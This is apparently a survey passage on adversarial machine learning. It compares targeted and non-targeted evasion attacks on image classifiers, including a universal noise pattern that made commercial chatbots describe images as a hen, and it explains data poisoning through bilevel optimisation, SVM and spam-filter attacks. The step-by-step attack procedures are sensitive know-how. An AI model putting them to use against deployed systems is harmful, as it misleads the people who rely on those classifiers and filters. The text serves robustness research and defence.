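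In the three-class example with a budget of 0.5, a non-targeted attack can miss an error that exists. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and climbs the non-targeted margin, which is the larger of B and C, minus A. If the start is in the half of the allowed region where B is ahead of C, the attacker climbs towards B and reaches (0.3, 0.4), where B is 3.5 and the model is wrong. In the other half, the attacker climbs towards C and stalls at (0, −0.5), where C is only 2. The budget allows no further movement in that direction, and every small move back lowers the margin. Searching from two random starts finds the error 75% of the time, whereas running one search for B and one for C always finds it.

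Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, made the same point with a one-dimensional example and built an attack on it, MultiTargeted. At each restart, the attack picks a different wrong class t and maximizes z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class y. Despite its name, MultiTargeted is a non-targeted attack made of targeted searches. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the loss doesn't need a max over the other classes, and it helps if a third class overtakes t.

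Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds an error in a linear model if one exists, provided it runs one search per wrong class and the budget is convex, as L2 and L-infinity budgets are. This works because a difference between two linear logits has no local maxima below its highest value. The largest of several such differences can have them, as at (0, −0.5). The researchers also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. An ordinary search with two starts found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.4% of those where just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Ordinary searches therefore do worse when fewer errors are available, as in a well-defended model.

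No such guarantee exists for deep networks, so Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks using equal amounts of computation. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each attack took 180,000 gradient steps per image, and MultiTargeted did slightly better than a carefully tuned ordinary search. The network from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.05% under MultiTargeted and 44.51% under the ordinary search. For another network, trained with the TRADES method, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the ordinary search did slightly better, with 88.21% against 88.43% after 1.8 million steps each. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the MNIST network being less nearly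 linear around each image, which made using many random starts more important than the choice of class.

The choice of attack can change the ranking of two defences. An earlier study attacked two ImageNet networks with random targets and found the one with extra noise-removing blocks more robust. That network also did better under an ordinary non-targeted search, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The extra blocks may have made many of the wrong classes harder to reach but not the nearest ones, in which case a random target would usually miss the weakness.

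### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that runs without tuning. It counts a photograph as safe only if all four attacks fail.

- A projected gradient search raises the cross-entropy loss on the correct label. It is non-targeted and adjusts its own step size.
- The same search runs against nine wrong classes in turn, using a margin described below.
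- An attack named FAB looks for the smallest change that works, also for nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack is non-targeted and changes the image at random, keeping what helps. It uses no gradients.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits. FAB is run with targets partly because its non-targeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes.

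The margin in the targeted gradient search solves a problem that has nothing to do with targets. Multiply all the logits of the three-class model by 100 and it makes the same decisions everywhere, but its probability for A becomes so close to 1 that a computer working with ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The attacker sees flat ground. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference of logits:

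(z_t − z_y) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits for the current image. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged.

They compared targeted and non-targeted versions of the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for the gradient search and 29 of 32 for FAB. Most of the differences were below three percentage points, but for one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the non-targeted gradient search and 35.9% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the non-targeted versions did better in most cases. The comparison slightly favours the targeted versions, which had nine runs per image against five. But four more runs probably can't explain a 12-point gap, since Gowal and colleagues saw little benefit from extra restarts of an ordinary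 search on CIFAR-10.

Gains from a better margin loss can be mistaken for gains from targeting. One of the CIFAR-10 models, which had the flat-gradient problem, kept a robust accuracy of 79.7% under the cross-entropy search. A non-targeted search with the rescaled margin lowered that to 44.5%, and targeting each class in turn lowered it to 41.2%, so nearly all of the drop came from changing the loss.

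AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell only slightly, from the reported 46% to 44.0% under both AutoAttack and the strongest attack by Gowal and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that gradient attacks would not lower accuracy much further, which was nearly right for their own model but badly wrong for some later ones.

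*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises anyone testing a defence to use both targeted and non-targeted attacks and to state which is which. AutoAttack runs both kinds automatically, and it became the standard measure of robustness through RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models and listed each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate from any attack. Other researchers have kept looking for stronger combinations. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), switching from a cross-entropy loss to a margin loss partway through a single run lowered robust accuracy by about one further percentage point on average.

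*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports that AutoAttack was still the state of the art on RobustBench in July 2024, but criticises its choice of targets. AutoAttack tries only nine classes out of 1,000 and picks them by logit, which doesn't distinguish B from C in the three-class example. Melamed and colleagues instead take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and divide each one's logit gap from the correct class by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. This is the calculation that gave 0.4 and 1.0 above, and they prove that for a linear model it identifies the class that needs the smallest L2 change. They then run the targeted gradient search on the nine classes with the smallest results.

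On the robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested, this attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and a few more, using about 1,900 passes through the network per image compared with AutoAttack's 9,727. For two of the extra ImageNet photographs, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack's targeted searches had never tried them.

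## How much harder it is to force a chosen answer

Making a model give a chosen wrong answer takes at least as large a change to the input as making it give any wrong answer. How much larger depends mainly on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the model's parameters needs a somewhat larger change, but one still too small to notice. An attacker working from a surrogate model may cause errors most of the time but almost never get the intended one.

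### With full access to the model

Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a given wrong label. Because some labels are much easier to reach than others, they defined three cases:

- In the best case (for the attacker), they attack towards every wrong class and keep the one that needed the smallest change.
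- In the average case, they pick one wrong class at random.
- In the worst case, they attack towards every wrong class and keep the one that needed the largest change.

The best case therefore gives the cost of a non-targeted attack. These are the mean L2 changes for their own attack, which succeeded every time:

| Images | Classes | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
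| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, forcing a random target took three times as much change as causing any error, and forcing the hardest target took seven times as much. The spread is smaller with ten classes. On CIFAR-10 it is also slightly exaggerated, because the best case includes photographs that the network already misclassified. Excluding them would raise the best-case figure from 0.17 to about 0.21.

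The ImageNet figures are approximate too. Trying all 999 wrong classes would have taken too long, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of them. The nearest wrong class has only a one-in-ten chance of being in such a sample, so 0.32 is probably too high and 2.22 too low. (Their results table instead labels these columns "untargeted" and "least likely". The least likely class is not always the hardest to reach.)

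All of these changes are tiny. An image for Inception v3 contains 268,203 numbers, so an L2 change of 2.22 typically shifts each number by about 1.1 brightness levels out of 255. Causing any error takes a shift of about 0.16 levels. The first change is about seven times larger, but both are invisible, so the difference should give a defender little reassurance.

The "seven times" figure depends on how the change is measured. The best case took 48 altered pixels (L0) and the worst took 5,200, more than a hundred times as many. In L-infinity, the figures were 0.004 and 0.01, a ratio of 2.5. Brightness comes in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the best case was the smallest change an image file can store.

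The attacker's method matters more than the distance. The one-step gradient method caused an error on 100% of the ImageNet photographs, but it produced a random target on 2% and the hardest target on none. Carlini and Wagner had let it use a step of any size, so allowing a larger step would not have helped. A single step follows a straight line, which usually misses the target's region. The version with many small steps can change direction between steps, and it caused an error on 100% of the photographs, produced a random target on 99% and produced the hardest target on 98%.

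### On a model the attacker cannot see

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both kinds of attack on five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. They then prepared the attack on one network and tested the altered photographs on the other four.

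The non-targeted attacks transferred well. Networks other than the one used to prepare them misclassified about 80% of the photographs on average, with a range of 61% to 95% depending on the pair of networks. The targeted attacks produced the intended label every time on the network used to prepare them, but only about 1.5% of the time on average on the others, with a range of 0% to 4%. The changes were the same size in both experiments, about 23 brightness levels, or some twenty times Carlini and Wagner's worst case. Larger changes did not make the targeted attacks more successful on the other networks.

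To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared the networks' gradients for the same photographs and found them nearly perpendicular. They also mapped the labels each network gave across a flat slice of image space around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the slice followed VGG-16's gradient and the other followed a random direction. All five networks recognised the fish only in a small central area, and the boundaries of these areas nearly coincided. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label. No network used more than 21 of its 1,000 labels in the slice.

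A non-targeted attack only has to move the image out of the central area, whose boundary is roughly the same across the networks. A targeted attack has to move it into one particular region outside that area, and that region may be somewhere else in the second network. The number 21 comes from one slice through one photograph, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the failure of the one-step method above.

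Non-targeted attacks can transfer even when the models' gradients are nearly at right angles, as a simplified linear example shows. Suppose each model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that all these parts are at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two models' gradients is then only 0.1. A step of length 1 along the first model's gradient moves that model's score by 3.16 and the second model's by 0.32. If both scores must move the same distance to change the answer, a change ten times larger than the first model required will also fool the second. Liu and colleagues' changes were large enough to allow for that. But a large change also moves the scores of hundreds of other labels in the second model, and any of them can overtake the target.

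Their remedy was to attack four networks at once and test on the fifth. The attack raises the target class's average probability across the four. In the linear example, averaging partly cancels the parts unique to each model, so a step of length 1 now moves each of the four scores by 1.80 and the unseen fifth score by 0.55, up from 0.32. The attack is somewhat weaker on the known models than before, but stronger on the unknown one.

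The unseen network gave the target label for 38% to 46% of the photographs when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because two close relatives were still among the four surrogates. The changes were larger than before, about 30 levels, but size alone can't explain the improvement, since larger changes had not helped with a single surrogate. The ensemble also improved non-targeted attacks, which succeeded on 94% to 100% of the photographs with changes of only about 17 levels.

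Liu and colleagues also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted photographs prepared on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the real object, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For those prepared on the ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. Most of the attacks that missed their target would therefore have succeeded as non-targeted attacks.

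### The gap in 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how far methods have come since then. It runs five of the same attacks in both versions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The figures below are averages over seven networks that the attacks had not used and that had no special defence:

| Attack | Any wrong label | The chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85% | 78% |
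| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| OPS | 96% | 24% |
| STM | 79% | 15% |

All five average the gradient over many altered versions of the photograph, so that the result depends less on quirks of the surrogate. BSR, for example, cuts the picture into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. L2T learns which combination of alterations to use at each step, and it is the only one that causes a chosen error almost as often as it causes any error. OPS is the best at causing any error but one of the weaker ones at causing a chosen error, so a method's non-targeted success rate does not reliably predict its targeted success rate.

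The gap is probably wider than the table shows, because the targeted attacks took 300 steps and the non-targeted ones took 10. On the Visformer network, one of the seven victims, L2T's targeted attack produced the chosen label for 93.6% of the photographs, while its non-targeted attack produced an error of any kind for only 88.0%. Every chosen label is also an error, so with the same number of steps the second figure would almost certainly be at least as high as the first.

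Liu and colleagues' ensemble method works much less well as a targeted attack on newer networks. On the four victims that use transformers, a newer design than the networks of 2016, it caused an error for 54% of the photographs on average but produced the chosen label for only 0.6%. Its earlier success depended on larger changes to the images and, it seems, on surrogates that resembled the victim. MBA, a later ensemble method that attacks many sampled variants of a network, produced the chosen label for 41% of the photographs on the same four victims.

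Against a network trained on adversarial examples, four of the five targeted attacks in the table produced the chosen label for at most 0.2% of the photographs, while OPS did so for 45%. The non-targeted versions had success rates between 45% and 61%. Even very weak non-targeted attacks had a rate of about 40%, which suggests that the network mislabels many of the photographs without any attack. Such mistakes raise the non-targeted rate but hardly affect the targeted one, so comparing the two is misleading.

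### Attacks that learn what the target looks like

Some of the strongest recent targeted attacks learn in advance, from many photographs, how to add features of the target class, rather than computing a separate change for each photograph.

*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The generator first moves the photograph part of the way towards noise. A second version of the generator, trained against the surrogate, then turns the result back into a picture that the surrogate assigns to the target class. A final step limits the change to each pixel to at most 16/255. Before this step, the picture keeps the original's layout and colours but resembles the target, and traces of that resemblance remain afterwards.

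Using Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack by Chen and colleagues made six unseen networks give the chosen label for 74% of the photographs, averaged over eight target classes. The momentum method, which steadies its search by keeping a running total of past gradients, achieved 0.5%. However, Chen and colleagues' attack first requires 50,000 training steps, while the momentum method can start from a single photograph and any target.

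Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, need neither the victim's training data nor a surrogate trained for the same task. Their surrogate is CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions by turning both into lists of numbers that can be compared. The attack produces a single noise pattern for all photographs. It works like this when the target is "hen":

1. Add the pattern to a photograph, then rotate, shift and rescale the result slightly at random and blank out a few patches.
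2. Pass the altered and the clean photograph through CLIP and subtract one list of numbers from the other. The difference represents what the pattern added.
3. Do the same with words. Subtract the photograph's own label from "hen", and also from each of the other class names.
4. Adjust the pattern so that the picture difference points towards "hen" and away from the other classes. Repeat with new photographs.

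With a budget of 32/255, twice that of the benchmark above, the pattern made ImageNet networks classify between 41% and 85% of photographs as "hen", depending on the type of network. When Xu and colleagues left out the other class names in step 4, the success rate on four types of network fell from 63–85% to 14–25%. The names matter because a pattern that makes a picture more like a hen still fails if it makes the picture even more like a partridge.

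Some targets are easier than others, though the published evidence on this is thin. On CIFAR-10, average success rates for five targets ranged from 90% for "dog" to 98% for "truck". Against VGG networks alone, they ranged from 81% for "horse" to 97% for "truck". The main ImageNet results use only "hen", which has similar classes, such as "rooster", that the network may output instead. The average success rate rose from 70% to 95% when Xu and colleagues counted any photograph for which "hen" was among the network's top five answers, a much easier goal than making it the first answer.

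### When the answer is a sentence

A chatbot that describes pictures has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker has to target an idea rather than a class. If the target is "hen", the answer "a young chicken behind wire mesh" can reasonably count as a match. A person then has to decide which answers are close enough, as Liu and colleagues did with Clarifai's labels.

Xu and colleagues submitted 100 altered ImageNet photographs to each of three commercial models, with a budget of 16/255 and "hen" again as the target. They asked each model to classify concisely what was in the image, and sorted the answers into five groups:

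| The answer names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The hen and the real object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Some third object | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the hen described as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the real object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The researchers count the first two groups as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% for the three chatbots. Four earlier attacks that they tried on the same models succeeded between 1% and 11% of the time. All three chatbots date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

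Under a stricter rule that counts only the first group, the success rate against GPT-4o would fall from 54% to 16%. The right rule depends on what the attacker wants. If the answer mentions both a monkey and a hen, an attacker trying to hide the monkey from an automated filter has failed, but one trying to get the picture listed under poultry may have succeeded.

When a model gives each photograph a single label, every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted one. This rule can fail when the model answers in sentences, because it can report both the attacker's chosen object and the real one. If a targeted success means that the model reports a hen, and a non-targeted success means that it fails to report the real object, GPT-4o's rates are 54% and 20%. These definitions wrongly make a chosen error look easier to cause than an error of any kind.

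Comparing targeted and non-targeted attacks makes sense only if the same standard of success applies to both. If success means that the answer presents a false object as real, GPT-4o presented the hen in 54% of answers and any false object, including the hen, in 58%. If the answer must also leave out the real object, the figures are 16% and 20%. By either standard, the errors this attack caused were usually the intended one, quite unlike Liu and colleagues' results with a single surrogate. However, the pattern was designed to suggest a hen, and an attack designed to cause any error might have succeeded more often.

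### Does the wrong breed of dog count?

Non-targeted attacks count any error as a success, including mistakes that hardly matter, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Critics of non-targeted tests on ImageNet would rather not count these mistakes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio avoided most of them by targeting the least likely class.

Testing only against the hardest target class can make a model look safer than it is. Going by Carlini and Wagner's averages on ImageNet, an attacker with an L2 budget of 1 would usually fail to reach that class, but would have about three times the budget needed to cause an error of any kind. Some of those easier errors can still do harm. Mistaking a husky for a wolf matters much more in a system that guards sheep than in a photo album.

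People who want a guarantee can answer the critics more simply. A guarantee means that no change within the budget will alter a correct label, so a single confusion between two breeds disproves it. The model also has no information about which confusions matter. Two speed-limit signs look at least as similar as two sled dogs, and confusing the signs would matter to a driver.

A tester can satisfy both sides by stating which errors count. To ignore confusions between breeds, the tester can count an attack as successful only if the model gives a photograph of a dog a label that isn't a dog. Liu and colleagues pursued the same goal more crudely by picking distant targets by hand.

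*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference with separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret photographs, with L-infinity budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The attackers could not query the defences. A non-targeted attack earned a point for any wrong label, and a targeted attack only for the assigned one. A defence earned a point only for the correct label, whichever kind of attack it faced. If a targeted attack changed a dog's label to a breed other than the assigned label, neither the attack nor the defence earned a point.

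The same team won both attack tracks with the momentum method, scoring 0.78 out of 1 for non-targeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones. The targeted score is surprisingly high compared with the 1.5% that Liu and colleagues reported for a single surrogate, but transfer may explain little of it. The team had found that its targeted attacks did not transfer, so it aimed them directly at several widely used public networks. This would help whenever a competitor had built a defence on one of those networks.

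Kurakin and colleagues also calculated how well each attack did against the defence that resisted it best. The strongest non-targeted attack by this measure still caused errors on 34% of the photographs. None of the 65 targeted attacks ever produced the assigned label against its most resistant defence.

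## Before training or after it: poisoning and evasion defined

In the attacks measured so far, the attacker altered a photograph and then showed it to a trained model. An attacker can also act earlier, by tampering with the training data. Barreno and colleagues define the difference by the order of moves in a game between a defender, who wants a classifier that makes few mistakes, and an attacker, who gains from its mistakes.

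### Who moves when

Evasion is their exploratory game:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure, such as a type of network and a way to train it.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for producing test inputs.
3. The defender gathers training data, which the attacker can't influence, and trains a classifier f on it.
4. The attacker's procedure produces the test inputs. It may use f and the training data, as far as the attacker knows them.
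5. The defender pays for each mistake that f makes on those inputs.

Poisoning is the causative game, in which the attacker also picks a procedure for producing training data at step 2. The defender trains on the result at step 3. The attacker may control only a fraction of that data, or only bias it slightly. The attacker's procedure can't use f, because f doesn't exist yet. The model's parameters therefore depend on the poisoning attacker's data, whereas they are already fixed in an evasion attack.

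A causative attacker can also manipulate inputs at test time, and some attacks tamper with both training and test data. In the red herring attack, an example from Barreno and colleagues, the attacker puts a meaningless feature into every copy of a virus that the defender collects for training. The detector learns to treat the feature as essential, and the attacker then releases copies without it. Biggio and Roli likewise define a poisoning attacker as someone who can manipulate both training and test data.

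Much later writing treats poisoning and evasion as mutually exclusive. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. They describe backdoors, hidden rules that a trigger in the input activates, as the only published attacks that need control of both training and test data. The red herring attack looks like an older exception. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) also reserve test-time changes for backdoors in their survey of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. The disagreement matters less if "poisoning" and "evasion" describe changes to data rather than types of attacker, since one attacker can make both kinds of change.

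### A problem inside a problem

The non-targeted evasion attacker maximises L(x + δ, y; w) within the perturbation budget, and the parameters w stay constant throughout the search. For the poisoning attacker, let D be the honest training data, P the poison, and S a sample of correctly labelled inputs like those the model will meet later. The attacker solves

maximise L(S; w*) over the allowed choices of P, where w* is the w that minimises J(D ∪ P; w).

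J is the training objective, meaning the loss on the training data plus any penalty for extreme parameters. The budget limits how many points P may contain, and often what they may look like. The attacker's problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another, because judging a choice of P requires knowing which parameters training would produce from it.

That means poisoning takes much more computation than evasion. Testing one altered photograph takes a single pass through the network, while testing one altered training point takes a whole training run. Cinà and colleagues add that the two halves of the problem conflict, because training lowers the loss on the same kind of data where the attacker wants to raise it.

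### Six points and a threshold

A nearest-mean classifier is simple enough to retrain by hand. It averages the training points of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer mean. Suppose class 0 has training points at 0, 1 and 2, and class 1 has them at 7, 8 and 9. The means are 1 and 8, so the threshold between the classes is 4.5.

An input at 5.5 gets class 1. An evasion attacker who wants class 0 has to move it by just over 1, to below the threshold of 4.5. The threshold doesn't change, so every other input keeps its class.

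A poisoning attacker can leave the input unchanged and add one training point at 10, labelled 0. The mean of class 0 rises to 13/4 = 3.25, and the threshold to (3.25 + 8)/2 = 5.625. The classifier now assigns class 0 to the input at 5.5 and to every other input between 4.5 and 5.625. It still labels all six original points correctly, so testing it on those points would not reveal the attack.

In general, a point at p labelled 0 puts the threshold at (35 + p)/8:

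| Added point, labelled 0 | Mean of class 0 | Threshold | Original points now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.5 | None |
| 10 | 3.25 | 5.625 | None |
| 25 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 33 | 9 | 8.5 | 0, 1, 2 and 9 |
| 45 | 12 | 10 | 0, 1 and 2 |

With the poison at 33, the mean of class 0 is higher than that of class 1, so the classes swap sides: inputs above 8.5 get class 0 and inputs below it get class 1. This misclassifies four of the six original points. Moving the poison further out, to 45, does less damage, so the attacker can't just choose the most extreme value. A search that takes only small improving steps may also stop before it finds the best value.

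The effect of each poisoned point also depends on the size of the training set. With 300 honest points in each class and the same means, one point at 10 would move the threshold by only 0.015. The attacker would need 100 such points, again a quarter of the data labelled 0, to move it to 5.625. Researchers therefore usually state a poisoning budget as a share of the training data.

### Finding the slope without retraining each time

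Trial and error works when the poison is a single number, but a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, and testing a small change to each would take 784 training runs for one step of the search. Attackers need a gradient, which shows how the trained model would respond to a small change in each pixel of the poison without a separate training run for each one.

One way to get it is to replace the training problem with its optimality conditions, the equations that hold at its solution. The mean m of class 0 is the value that minimises the sum of squared distances to the points of that class. At the minimum the slope of that sum is zero:

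2(m − 0) + 2(m − 1) + 2(m − 2) + 2(m − p) = 0, or 8m − 6 − 2p = 0.

The equation must hold for any p the attacker picks. If p rises slightly, m must rise by 2/8 as much to keep the left side at zero, and the threshold rises by half of that, or 1/8 of the increase in p. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of moving the poison without retraining.

For a model with many parameters, the same reasoning gives

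∂w*/∂p = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇_w J)/∂p,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. In the example H is the single number 8, and the last factor is −2. Multiplying the result by the slope of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters gives the gradient the attacker needs.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this method on classifiers that draw the boundary with the widest possible margin between two classes. Their attack works like this:

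1. Copy a training image from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the classifier with this image included.
3. Use the optimality conditions to compute how each pixel affects the loss on a separate validation set.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and return to step 2.

The attack still retrains the model at every step, but no longer for every pixel. On pairs of digits such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs shown. The mislabelled copy from step 1 did much less harm before the search improved it. With so few training images, the results varied widely from run to run.

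If the training objective is convex, so that it has no false minima, the optimality conditions describe the trained model exactly. *Ridge regression* models, which predict a number from a weighted sum, have a convex objective. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) replaces the training problem with these conditions, which turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. The new problem is awkward because it has terms that multiply three unknowns together.

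*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes another shortcut, in which the attacker chooses the parameters first and then looks for data that would make training produce them. In the example above, an attacker who wants a threshold of 5.625 needs a class-0 mean of 3.25, and therefore a point at 4 × 3.25 − 3 = 10.

This approach is harder to apply to neural networks. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that the time needed to invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory with the square. For a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Some methods avoid writing H out, but the optimality conditions also require training to reach its minimum very precisely, which is often impractical for a network.

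Their alternative is to differentiate through training itself. Suppose each training step moves m halfway towards the average of the four class-0 points. If p rises by a small amount, that average rises by 0.25 times that amount. The rise in m is 0.125 times that amount after one step, 0.1875 after two and about 0.219 after three, approaching the exact answer of 0.25. A short training run can therefore give a usable slope. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 60 steps for a classifier of handwritten digits.

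Computing the slopes for all pixels together requires working backwards from the last training step to the first, using the parameters from every step. Storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues recover the parameters by undoing the training updates one at a time. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save a few states and rerun training from those to recover the rest. For 1,000 steps split into ten segments at each level, their method needs as much computation as four training runs and memory for roughly 30 states instead of 1,000.

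Exact gradients are not always useful. With ordinary training routines, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values, and they had to design smoother routines before the gradients helped. An attacker who doesn't run the victim's training can make such adjustments only to a surrogate. Still, better gradients can make an attack much stronger. Engstrom and colleagues' poisoning attack cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had cut it to 91%.

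### The labels in the attacker's objective

The poisoning problem above is non-targeted, because it raises the loss on correct labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues give a targeted version alongside it:

- Non-targeted: maximise L(S; w*), where the inputs in S have their correct labels.
- Targeted: minimise L(S′; w*), where S′ contains the same inputs with the labels the attacker wants.

Training works the same way in targeted and non-targeted poisoning. As in evasion, the two differ in the labels used in the attacker's objective and in the direction of the search. Those labels are separate from the labels on the poisoned training data, which the attacker may not control.

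They tried both versions on a simple ten-class digit classifier with 1,000 training images. In the non-targeted attack, poison making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error rate, and the extra errors were spread over all the digits. In the targeted attack, S′ consisted of 8s labelled as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and the classifier mistook most of the misclassified 8s for 3s. The error rates on the other digits hardly changed.

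The choice of victims enters the objective separately, through the inputs in S. Cinà and colleagues write a victim-specific attack as minimizing the sum of two losses. The first is the loss on ordinary inputs with their correct labels, and minimizing it keeps the model working for everyone else. The second is the loss on the victims with the labels the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer for the victims could instead raise the loss on their correct labels.

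### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested the dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes. Training this filter is mostly a matter of counting, so an attacker can predict the effect of the poison without any gradients. Before a small correction for rare words, the filter's score for a word is

s / (s + h),

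where s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 10 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17, which counts in a message's favour. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter learns from them as spam. The score rises to 0.69, which counts against any message that uses the word.

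Nelson and colleagues noticed that adding a word to the attack doesn't change the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack therefore includes every word the victim's legitimate mail might contain. The dictionary attack approximates this. If the attacker targets only one email and knows all the words in it, the shorter focused attack works just as well.

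| Attack | What the attacker knew | Attack messages | Share of training mail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, using 90,000 words common in online discussion groups | The language | 101, against 10,000 others | 1% | The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail |
| Focused | About 30% of the words in the email | 300, against 5,000 others | 6% | The label changed for 60% of the emails attacked |
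| Focused | About 50% of the words in the email | 100, against 5,000 others | 2% | The filter misclassified 32% of the emails attacked |

Nelson and colleagues give a share of 16% for the 300 messages, which doesn't match their own counts. They tried the focused attack on only 20 emails at a time, so its percentages are rough.

The 1% figure for the dictionary attack understates the attacker's share of the training data. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the words in the training data. Measuring the attacker's budget in messages is still reasonable if a defender would notice the number of messages, but a defender who looked at message length would notice these at once.

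The attacker in these tests could write any text in the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and the filter always trained on the attack messages as spam. This last restriction hinders the attacker little. The messages really are spam, so even a careful user labeling mail by hand would mark them as spam.

### What differs in practice

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Submit an input to the model | Get data into the training set |
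| Inputs affected | Those the attacker alters | Any whose answer depends on the changed parameters, altered or not |
| Duration | As long as the altered input fools the current model | Until someone retrains without the poison |
| Knowledge that helps | The finished model, a surrogate, or answers to queries | The learning procedure, the other training data, and the inputs to come |

Getting data into a training set can be fairly easy. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov note that an attacker usually can't edit an existing database but may be able to add new entries, for instance by submitting them to services that collect malicious programs for training. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malicious code and lets users dispute its verdicts. A user who keeps sending false corrections could gradually poison the tool. If the victim pays an outside company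 to train the model, an attacker may also run the whole training process. Cinà and colleagues note that an attack that lowers general accuracy would fail in that case, because the customer would test the model and reject it.

Evasion and poisoning of spam filters differ in whose mail they affect. A spammer can evade a filter by adding harmless words to an advertisement, which helps that advertisement get through without affecting anyone else's mail. The dictionary attack, a form of poisoning, blocks mail that the attacker has never seen. This can also benefit the spammer, since a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off and then see all the advertisements.

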